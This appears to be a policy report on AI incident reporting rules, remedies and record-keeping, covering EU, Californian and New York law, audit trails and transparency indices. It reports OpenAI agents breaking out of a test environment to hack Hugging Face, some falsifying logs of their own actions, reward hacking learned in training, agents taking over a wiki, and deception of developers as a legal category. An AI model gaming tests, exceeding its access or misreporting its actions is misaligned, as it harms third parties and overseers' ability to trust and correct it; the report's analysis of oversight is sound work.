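### What the law wants to hear about, and how soon

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports for the companies that have signed it, including OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces those deadlines. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of SB 53, which gives California's deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's.

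| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
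| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code is the most detailed. A signatory must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report that analyzes the root cause within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

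California defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. (A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways.)
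3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The hack clearly wasn't any of the first three kinds, since nobody died or was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion.

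The fourth is less clear. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some entries about their own actions. The trials were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automatic marking program, not OpenAI's staff. But the program belonged to OpenAI, and the test was designed to elicit hacking, not falsified records. METR published this 16 days after the hearing, so the official may not have known about it. The state could still reasonably decide that the falsification didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe enough.

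New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it would probably have made no difference here, because the developer would have had nothing to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March aligned the RAISE Act with California's law.

OpenAI recognised its part in the breach on 20 July. If all three rules had applied and their deadlines had run from that date, the RAISE Act would have required a report by 23 July, the EU code by 25 July and SB 53 by 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July. The slow part of its response came before it recognised its part. The deadlines in California and the EU start only once a developer has found out, so a lab with poor monitoring gets more time to report than a lab with good monitoring.

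A legislature could fix this by starting the time limit when a reasonably careful developer would have known. It would then have to decide whose knowledge counts, since a team at OpenAI had seen agents break the rules in May. The change would also give companies a reason to make sure staff report such behaviour to senior managers.

OpenAI once fought SB 53 but has since asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Officials would learn more from a lower reporting threshold, but the public might not. CalMatters (2025) points out that nobody can obtain SB 53 incident reports through a public records request. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

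OpenAI seems to have reported an incident in Europe that it did not have to report. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and on 7 September the European Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that an abandoned website filling up with agents' messages meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. He credits the filing to a line in the code which says that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That line makes it easier for a company's lawyers to approve a report in a doubtful case. However, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they disclosed it.

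Under the code, signatories should also take account of near misses, or situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. The situations OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would be good examples.

### The White House's instruction

Late on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and fix any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", Stanciuc reported. Gold says the visa applications prompted the instruction and calls it a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over these companies.

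The legal force of the White House task force's instruction is doubtful. A task force cannot create new duties for private companies unless Congress has given the executive branch the power to do so, and Congress has passed no general law on reporting AI incidents. But a lab may have good reasons to comply. In July, OpenAI was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model, and a company in that position is unlikely to dispute whether the government's instruction is binding.

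It is also unclear which incidents a company should report. Gold describes the instruction as covering "any instances of rogue behavior". If that includes every time a coding agent goes beyond what it was told to do, the government will receive thousands of reports about overwritten files and could have trouble finding the next false police tip among them. A rule limited to grave cases might not cover the visa applications that led to the instruction.

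In November the Force moved to limit regulatory liability for firms that report incidents. Suppose an incident carries a $10 million penalty, and a regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it unaided. Reporting it costs the firm $10 million, while staying silent costs an expected $3 million, so a firm that cares only about money won't report it. If the penalty for firms that report falls to $2 million, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent.

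In this example, the government also needn't waive the penalty entirely. It could keep the penalty for reported incidents at $10 million and raise the penalty for concealed ones above $33.3 million, which would have the same effect without rewarding carelessness. Under a compromise used in American aviation, pilots who promptly report a violation to NASA's safety reporting system can avoid a penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

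A limit on what regulators can impose doesn't stop victims from suing. It also gives little protection to a company that fears state officials more than federal ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach in August.

### What an effective remedy is

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) give the fullest account of what a company owes its victims, apart from what a court might award. They are not binding law, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them, and BSR's assessment of generative AI relies on them. Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to human rights harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. If the harm is linked to its products only through a business relationship, it should use its influence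 to prevent the harm but need not provide the remedy itself.

A remedy can take several forms:

- an apology
- restitution, which puts victims back where they were
- rehabilitation, such as medical or psychological care
- compensation, financial or otherwise
- punishment of those responsible
- a guarantee that the harm won't happen again

The Principles also state that a complaints process should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of learning. A company that runs its own process should consult the people who will use it when designing it. A complaints form is no use to somebody who doesn't know that a system has harmed them, so an accessible process depends on the company notifying the people harmed.

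Hugging Face's claim was mostly commercial, but the list still helps in judging what it received. OpenAI helped with the investigation, shared its findings and promised changes to prevent a repeat. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked for $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This looks like far more than restitution. If 50 employees had each spent four weeks on the incident at $5,000 a week, their time would have cost $1 million. His request makes more sense as a contribution to preventing similar attacks on everyone.

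Delangue could meet OpenAI's executives and make demands in public. Most people harmed by a generative AI product can't.

### The pictures made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot developed by xAI, to undress people in photographs. Someone would post an ordinary picture of herself, and a stranger would have Grok edit it to show her in a bikini or less clothing and publish the result as a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The number of victims is certainly large, but the exact figure is uncertain because the group extrapolated from a sample and didn't establish how many pictures showed real people without their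 consent.

The company withdrew the feature in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app remained available. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that it would block everyone from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after that announcement still got sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people pictured did not consent.

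The company was wrong to begin by restricting the feature to paying users, even though they are easier to identify. A developer that hosts its own product can turn off a feature within hours, and nobody would have suffered much from being unable to edit photographs of strangers for two weeks. The company could then have tested its filters and restored the harmless uses. Instead, it left the feature on while it looked for a filter that worked, so the women in the photographs were harmed each time a filter failed.

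Withdrawing a feature also does nothing about the pictures that already exist. By the standard of the Guiding Principles, a good remedy would have started with the company searching for those pictures itself. Many were public replies beneath the original photographs, so it could have found and deleted a large share of them without waiting for complaints. It could have told each woman what it had removed, blocked further uploads of the same files and preserved evidence for her in case she wanted to go to the police or sue, as some victims have done. For those who suffered most, it could have paid for counselling and offered compensation. (European regulators have opened inquiries into the case.)

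American law gives victims a partial remedy. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. That deadline is short enough to be useful, but the victim must find the image and request its removal. The Act defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures, even humiliating ones. The removal requirement also took effect four months after the pictures spread in January, too late for the women in them.

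No remedy can fully undo the harm to victims, because anyone could have saved a copy of the images. Developers therefore have a strong reason to spend more on prevention and to test an image editor before release on easily foreseeable requests, such as requests to undress people.

### Correcting the cause and publishing the findings

A developer can stop a harm without understanding it. OpenAI repaired a hole in its test environment on 5 July, and agents found another on 8 July. OpenAI could have simply kept repairing holes as agents found them, but it later investigated why the agents kept trying.

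One cause was the test, which included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. Another cause was earlier training, in which agents had sometimes received a reward after getting round a restriction. OpenAI thinks this may have taught them to do it more often.

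OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly, extended its monitoring and changed its training to discourage such behaviour. The isolation is the easiest of these to verify, because a tester can try to get out. It is much harder to establish whether training has changed a model's inclinations. OpenAI should also let an agent report "this task seems impossible" without penalty, so that it has less reason to break into somebody else's computers for the answer.

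On 26 August, 36 days after its first statement, OpenAI published its technical report. No rule in California or the EU required such a detailed public account. The same day, METR published its own report, which ran to 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

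METR is unusually open about the limits of this work. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what is noted in the report. It also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting judgements.

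The biggest limit of METR's investigation was that it covered what the agents did, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents, but mostly OpenAI's own account of what its staff did. METR's researchers could read the reasoning of an agent that decided to join the attack, but it was not their job to ask the on-call team why the test continued after 27 June.

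## What must a developer record?

METR could read an agent's reasoning because OpenAI's systems had logged it. The on-call team's reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June would be in a different kind of record, if anybody wrote them down. A developer needs four kinds:

| Kind of record | Typical contents | Main readers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Training data, design, known limits | Companies that build on the model, regulators | What is this system, and what is it fit for? |
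| Decisions | Risk judgements, launch approvals, objections | Senior managers, regulators, courts | Who chose this, and why? |
| Procedures | Tests, reviews, sign-offs | Auditors | Did staff follow the steps the company had promised? |
| Use | Logs, complaints, incidents | Engineers, investigators, people harmed | What happened? |

Complete records of one kind don't make up for missing records of another. In the case of the wrong loan fee, the lab might have written in its model description that the model misreads long tables. The software firm's test results might show four wrong answers to 50 questions about fees, and the bank's log might show what the assistant told each customer. The regulator would still not know why the firm released the product despite those errors. Perhaps a manager accepted them because the bank had promised to check every answer about fees, or perhaps no manager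 saw the test results.

### From datasheets to audit trails

The standard formats developers use to describe datasets and models date from the late 2010s. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do, explaining why the data was collected, what it contains and which uses it suits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. These short documents give a model's intended uses and compare how well it works for different groups of people. The system cards that labs now publish with major models follow the same idea but are much longer.

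In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure in which a company's own auditors follow a product through five stages before its release. The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might hurt, map the people involved, collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, test the product, and compare the results with the company's stated principles.

A datasheet or model card describes a system at one moment, usually its release. Engineers' tools keep a far fuller history of each training run, including its settings and the version of the code, but they often omit who approved a change and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording technical events and human decisions in one chronological trail. Staff would record three kinds of decision: approvals, statements that something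 is true (such as "we have a licence for this data"), and waivers, which allow an exception to the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. When OpenAI switched off safeguards for its hacking test, a waiver would have recorded who allowed it, for which test and until when.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models mostly require providers to describe their models. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's tasks, size, licence, training data, computing power and energy use. The documentation must also explain the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them.

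The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for these records. Tick-boxes beside each field show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The lab must give those companies their part without waiting for a request, and must normally answer their further questions within 14 days. Officials get their part only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose. Labs have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

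In the form's "Decision rationale" field, the lab explains how and why it made its key design choices in training. The recommended length is 200 words, compared with 400 for the training process and up to 300 for the kinds of system the model could go into. A lab can list its choices in 200 words but can hardly explain a contested one. The field is also only for officials, so the software firm behind the loan assistant would learn what sort of data the lab used but not why it chose that data. And because the field covers training, a lab can fill it in without explaining why it released the model.

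A lab that has signed the code must explain more if its model carries systemic risk. Before release, it sends the AI Office a safety and security report. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this report must include:

- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, with the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- how the lab decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision

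This is the strongest requirement about a decision in any of these rules. The second item is particularly useful because it makes the lab write down in advance what would change its decision. For example, if the lab released a model partly because the model couldn't break into a well-defended network, it must update the report once the model can. The lab must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see some of the test data behind its summary.

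The list does not include objections from the lab's own staff. For its other key decisions about systemic risk, a signatory must keep track of the information but may leave it scattered and compile it only when the AI Office asks. This saves work, and scattered notes are still good evidence if they were written at the time. But people who write a summary after the AI Office's request already know how things turned out, so the original notes need dates, and the AI Office should ask for the notes as well.

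From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to record more about individual choices. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires them to document decisions about trade-offs made to meet the AI Act's requirements. A recruitment tool's developer might have to explain why it chose a slightly less accurate model whose rankings recruiters could understand. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", which makes it harder for a company to claim later that no specific person had judged the tests good enough.

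The minimum periods for keeping records vary widely:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model documentation, including old versions, under the code | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| Safety documentation for models with systemic risk, under the code | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| Information about serious incidents, under the code | 5 years |
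| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| Logs of a high-risk system | 6 months |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows that the ten-year rule for high-risk systems also covers quality management documents and any changes approved by outside assessors. Providers must keep logs for at least six months, according to the text on activemind.legal, and longer if the system's purpose makes that appropriate. Article 26 of the Act sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. The ten years for which a provider must keep a system's description is 20 times the minimum for its logs.

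### California and the ISO standard

SB 53 imposes its most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. In AGORA's copy of the law, the framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

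With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses and summarises the risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. The statute also accepts a system card with the same information, a practice that researchers first proposed. The developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

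If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require it to justify releasing a particular model. A developer that raises a danger threshold must explain why in public. If it decides that a new model falls just below the threshold, it must publish a summary of the result but not its reasoning.

According to CalMatters, a separate Californian law has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post documentation of the data they used to train their generative AI systems. The law covers systems that they offer to Californians and have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. It isn't limited to the largest labs.

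ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how a company manages AI in general. A company that wants a certificate must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and keep evidence of all this. It must also list which of the standard's controls it applies, such as technical documentation and event logs, and justify leaving any out. The standard is good for procedures, because an outside auditor can check whether staff followed the company's process. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a certificate doesn't show that any particular product was safe to launch.

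Together, these rules should produce good descriptions of models and a fair amount of information about tests. They require much less about individual decisions, except where the risk is catastrophic or the product is on the EU's high-risk list, and most decisions that affect users meet neither condition.

### A record of one decision

Suppose a company runs a general chatbot with 400,000 users. It wants the chatbot to remember facts from one conversation to the next, so that a vegetarian doesn't have to mention it every time she asks for a recipe. A complete record of the decision could look like this, with names in place of the job titles:

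| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer automatic memory to 10% of users from 21 September 2026. It stays off until a user turns it on. |
| Approver | Head of product, 14 September 2026 |
| Versions | Chatbot 5.2, memory software 1.3, privacy filter 7 |
| Options considered | (1) No memory. (2) Memory only when a user types "remember this". (3) Automatic memory, off by default. (4) Automatic memory, on by default. |
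| Reasons for option 3 | Users often complain about repeating themselves. Only 4% of trial users ever typed "remember this". Option 4 would store facts about people who never chose it. |
| Evidence | Four-week trial with 2,000 users. With permission, reviewers read 1,500 stored memories and found 45 (3%) about health, sex or religion, which the filter should have blocked. In a deletion test, 6 of 200 deleted facts came back in later answers. After a repair, none of 200 did. |
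| Evidence missing | No test on devices that several people share. No test with users under 18. |
| Objection | The privacy engineer prefers option 2. She estimates 72,000 sensitive memories at full launch and fears that a shared tablet will reveal an illness or a pregnancy. |
| Response | The head of product accepts the estimate but thinks option 2 would help too few people, and has limited the launch instead. The privacy engineer still disagrees. |
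| Conditions | Adults only. Before launch, fewer than 10 sensitive memories in a new sample of 2,000. A visible sign whenever an answer uses a memory. |
| Stop if | A weekly sample contains more than 1% sensitive memories, or any user sees a memory from another account. The on-call engineer can turn memory off without asking. |
| Review | 14 December 2026, by the head of product and the privacy engineer. Memory turns off on 31 December unless the head of product renews the approval. |

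The engineer's estimate assumes that 30% of users turn memory on and that the chatbot stores 20 facts about each of them. That makes 2.4 million memories, and 3% of them is 72,000. Launching to 10% of users with a filter that meets the new condition reduces the number to below 1,200. Both the engineer and the head of product now know what number they are disagreeing about, though the head of product can still reasonably find it acceptable and the engineer can reasonably disagree.

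Suppose that in November a man borrows his wife's tablet to look for dinner ideas, and the chatbot suggests dishes that are safe in pregnancy before she has told him she is pregnant. An investigator with this record can see that the company had foreseen this harm, knew it hadn't tested shared devices, and went ahead, and can also check whether staff met the conditions. Without the record, the company might say that nobody could have predicted the harm, and might even believe this if the engineer had left.

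A company's lawyer might advise against keeping such a record because the engineer's objection would help the wife if she sued. The record would also help the company, since it shows a trial, a repair, a limited launch and a rule for stopping, which are evidence of reasonable care. A company that expects lawsuits may still prefer to have sensitive discussions by phone. A legislature could discourage this by letting courts draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company has no record of a major launch decision, much as the EU's new product rules let courts presume a defect when a developer withholds evidence.

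The other common objection is the paperwork. If the tests already exist, writing this page might take two hours, so recording 20 decisions a year would take one working week. Minor changes, such as a new button, wouldn't need a record. A company could require one whenever a change affects what data the product keeps, what it can do without approval or who may use it, and whenever somebody wants to switch off a safeguard.

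None of the AI rules above would clearly require this record, because a chatbot's memory of someone's pregnancy is neither a catastrophic risk nor a use on the EU's high-risk list. EU data protection law comes closest, since it would probably require the company to write an impact assessment covering why it needs the data, the risks to people and how it will address those risks. The assessment would include much of the evidence in the table, but the law doesn't expressly require the rejected options or the engineer's continuing disagreement.

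### Reconstructing what an agent did

A decision record explains why a product has a certain power, but an investigator also needs to know how the product used it. Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays €780 for varnish that never arrived. A useful audit trail would contain entries like these:

| Time | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:02:11 | Invoice 8841 arrives, and the system stores a copy | Which document the agent read |
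| Mon 09:02:12 | Model version, instructions version 14 and the €1,000 limit are in force, with the finance manager's approval of 2 March | The rules, and who set them |
| Mon 09:02:15 | The agent looks up order 5512, and the warehouse system returns "received 6 March" | What information the agent had |
| Mon 09:02:18 | The agent requests payment for Tuesday afternoon, and the payment software accepts | What the agent tried to do and what the software allowed |
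| Tue 08:40:00 | The accountant opens the list of 24 payments and cancels none | Whether a person could have stopped it |
| Tue 15:00:00 | The bank confirms the transfer | What actually happened |
| Fri 10:15:00 | The warehouse reports the varnish missing, and an employee corrects the delivery record | How the firm found the error |

The entry at 09:02:15 shows that the agent followed its rules on the information it had. Somebody in the warehouse had ticked the wrong order. If the trail recorded only the invoice and the payment, the firm might blame the model and replace it, and it would lose money again the next time somebody ticked the wrong order.

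The trail records the order of events, but people still have to work out the cause, a limit that Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The finance manager must ask the warehouse staff why they ticked the wrong order, and may learn that a badly designed screen misled them.

Each entry should use the same identifiers for the model, the data and the installation, so that an investigator can match the furniture maker's records with those of the software firm and the lab. The trail should also record each handover of work from one agent to another, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends. Without that entry, if one agent had read the invoice and another had paid it, an amount that changed between them would look like the second agent's mistake.

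Logs often omit who delegated what and who was checking it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work because many serious failures come from confusion over these roles. Tuesday's first entry is a modest example of what to add. It shows that the accountant had the list in front of her, though it doesn't show that she read it.

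The necessary logs may also belong to another company. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, points out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output while another company holds the record of the step that went wrong. The furniture maker should settle its access to the software firm's logs in the contract, before there is a dispute.

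The AI Act will require automatic logging only for high-risk systems, so the requirement won't cover the invoice agent. activemind.legal's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the logs: spotting risks and substantial changes, helping the provider monitor its product, and helping the deployer monitor its use. The logs might also help explain to a rejected job applicant what happened to her application, though that isn't one of the three purposes. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who checked each match.

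### Protecting the record from alteration

An audit trail is weak evidence if the company under investigation can edit it undetected. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain to expose such edits. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text, and changing even one character changes the code. Each entry in the trail includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes the finance manager's limit from €1,000 to €500 in an old entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An auditor can find the mismatch by recalculating the hashes in order.

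With a simple chain, this check can miss tampering. A person with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still matches. The furniture maker can prevent this by sending the latest hash to its outside accountants every night. Nobody could then rewrite anything up to the previous night without producing a mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues say the check shows that nobody has altered or cut short the trail, which is too strong for a simple chain, but they also suggest additions of this kind, including outside timestamps, storage that cannot be overwritten and digital signatures for each writer.

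A hash chain also can't correct an entry that was false when it was written, and some of OpenAI's agents have falsified entries about their own actions. The payment software should therefore record the payments, the warehouse system should record the deliveries, and the agent should not have permission to write to either log. The agent's account of its reasons is worth keeping as a clue, labelled as the agent's own.

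Ojewale and colleagues built a small, free program that adds a hash-chained audit trail to common training and web software with little extra code. They haven't tested it in a working company, and they leave open whether staff would behave differently if they knew the trail existed. A busy product can generate millions of entries, so the company needs a way to search them.

### Trade secrets and privacy

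Labs have legitimate reasons to keep some records from competitors. EU officials who receive a lab's documentation must keep it confidential, under the European Commission's *Article 53*. In California, a developer may black out trade secrets in the reports it publishes, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years.

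Companies can use hashes for the same purpose. Suppose the lab has a confidential report on how well its model reads tables. It gives the software firm the report's reference number and hash, with a digital signature. If a court orders the lab to produce the report two years later, anyone can check that it is the original. The hash helps with disputes, but the software firm still doesn't learn how well the model reads tables, which it needed to know before building a loan assistant. The lab should also give it the main results.

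Privacy is harder to reconcile with record-keeping, because the best evidence of what went wrong is often the most personal. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent. Tracing its mistakes requires a record that may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest keeping separate layers of records with different access and retention rules. They would judge these records by whether users, regulators and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

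For the loan assistant, one layer could contain the time, the software versions and the topic of each conversation, without the customer's name. The bank could keep this layer for years and use it to find every conversation about early repayment during the faulty week. It would keep the text of the conversations in a locked store that staff could open only for a complaint or an investigation, and the system would log each time they opened it.

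The text of each conversation should stay outside the hash chain, with only its hash inside, so that the bank can delete the text when the law requires it without breaking the chain. But a hash alone doesn't hide short pieces of information. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possibilities, and a computer can quickly try them all. The bank should add a secret random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

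Employees are entitled to privacy too, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for watching them. The furniture maker could log how many seconds the accountant spends on each payment, but it would learn more about its oversight by planting a few false invoices each month, as suggested earlier.

Deleting all conversations on the same schedule would serve the bank's customers badly. A customer may ask about the early repayment fee and repay the loan two years later. If the bank deletes all conversations after six months, the evidence of its answer will be gone before she discovers the charge. If it keeps them all for ten years, it will hold a lot of private information that it doesn't need. It could instead delete ordinary conversations after a few months and keep its answers about fees until the loan ends. It could also email each customer a copy of any answer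 about fees, so that she has evidence even if the bank loses its log.

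## Do the records make developers answerable?

The bank could keep its answers about fees for years and still refuse to show them to anyone. Outsiders rarely see an AI company's internal records, so researchers have mostly measured what companies publish.

### Transparency, marked out of 100

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The questions cover what went into each model, the model itself and its release, and how people use it afterwards. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two researchers marked each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their marks or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

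The final average was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025, but much of this movement may come from changes in the method rather than in how open companies were. In 2024 companies could earn points for information they published for the first time in their submissions. In 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added xAI and Midjourney, the two lowest scorers. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the new criteria when it announced the fall.

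Some of the decline is real. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it had used for training.

All 13 companies published their terms of use, but only four tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

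Companies earn points for disclosing test results however bad they are, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. But measuring disclosure can increase it. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security promises to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed this, some of them because of the index.

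### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers looked up 45 facts about each agent, eight of which concerned safety. They relied on public documents and companies' corrections, and did not test the agents.

They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and they found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. For most other agents, a buyer can at best read about the underlying model, which may behave differently once it has tools and permissions. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same imbalance, with plenty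 of information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

A company may have run a test even if its entry is empty, but the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some completed entries also reveal little. HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its system, but not how the firm tried or what it found.

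The gaps were largest for agents that businesses build into their own work, where 66% of safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. The furniture maker would therefore be choosing its invoice agent from the worst-documented group. Four of the 30 agents, including IBM's watsonx, had no documented way to stop them. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 was for disclosures about its model, so the accountant could not have used it to find out whether she could stop the agent.

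### Incomplete, late or inconsistent

How complete a company's documents look depends on who scores them. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, put xAI among the best, at about 80%, although Wan and colleagues had given it 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues gave nearly half the marks to topics such as hacking risk and resistance to manipulation, while Wan and colleagues asked much more about data, computing power and use. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models vote on whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. Neither group could check whether most of the companies' statements were true. Both groups agree that safety information is patchy, and the *Atlas* found the biggest gaps on deception, hallucinations and child safety.

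Documentation for open-weight models often contains warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). A bank can't base a decision on such a warning, because it applies to every language model.

Records can also come too late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, despite earlier promises to the US government and at an international summit, as Fortune (2025) reported. Customers had to decide whether to adopt the model before they could read about its risks.

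Companies also word many of their safety commitments too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether they have kept them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was about 18%.

Some commitments are clear enough to check. The table shows three disputes described in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes in these policies.

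| Company | Its own rule | What it released | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | A coding model that scored 71.9%, one week after publishing the rule | The rule did not apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misbehaviour by models with "High" hacking ability | GPT-5.3-Codex, its first such model, with measures that it admitted might not appear to meet the rule | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that could also work alone for long periods |
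| Google | New risk tests after a material rise in performance | An update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro | The earlier tests still applied, and extra tests had confirmed that the update was safe |

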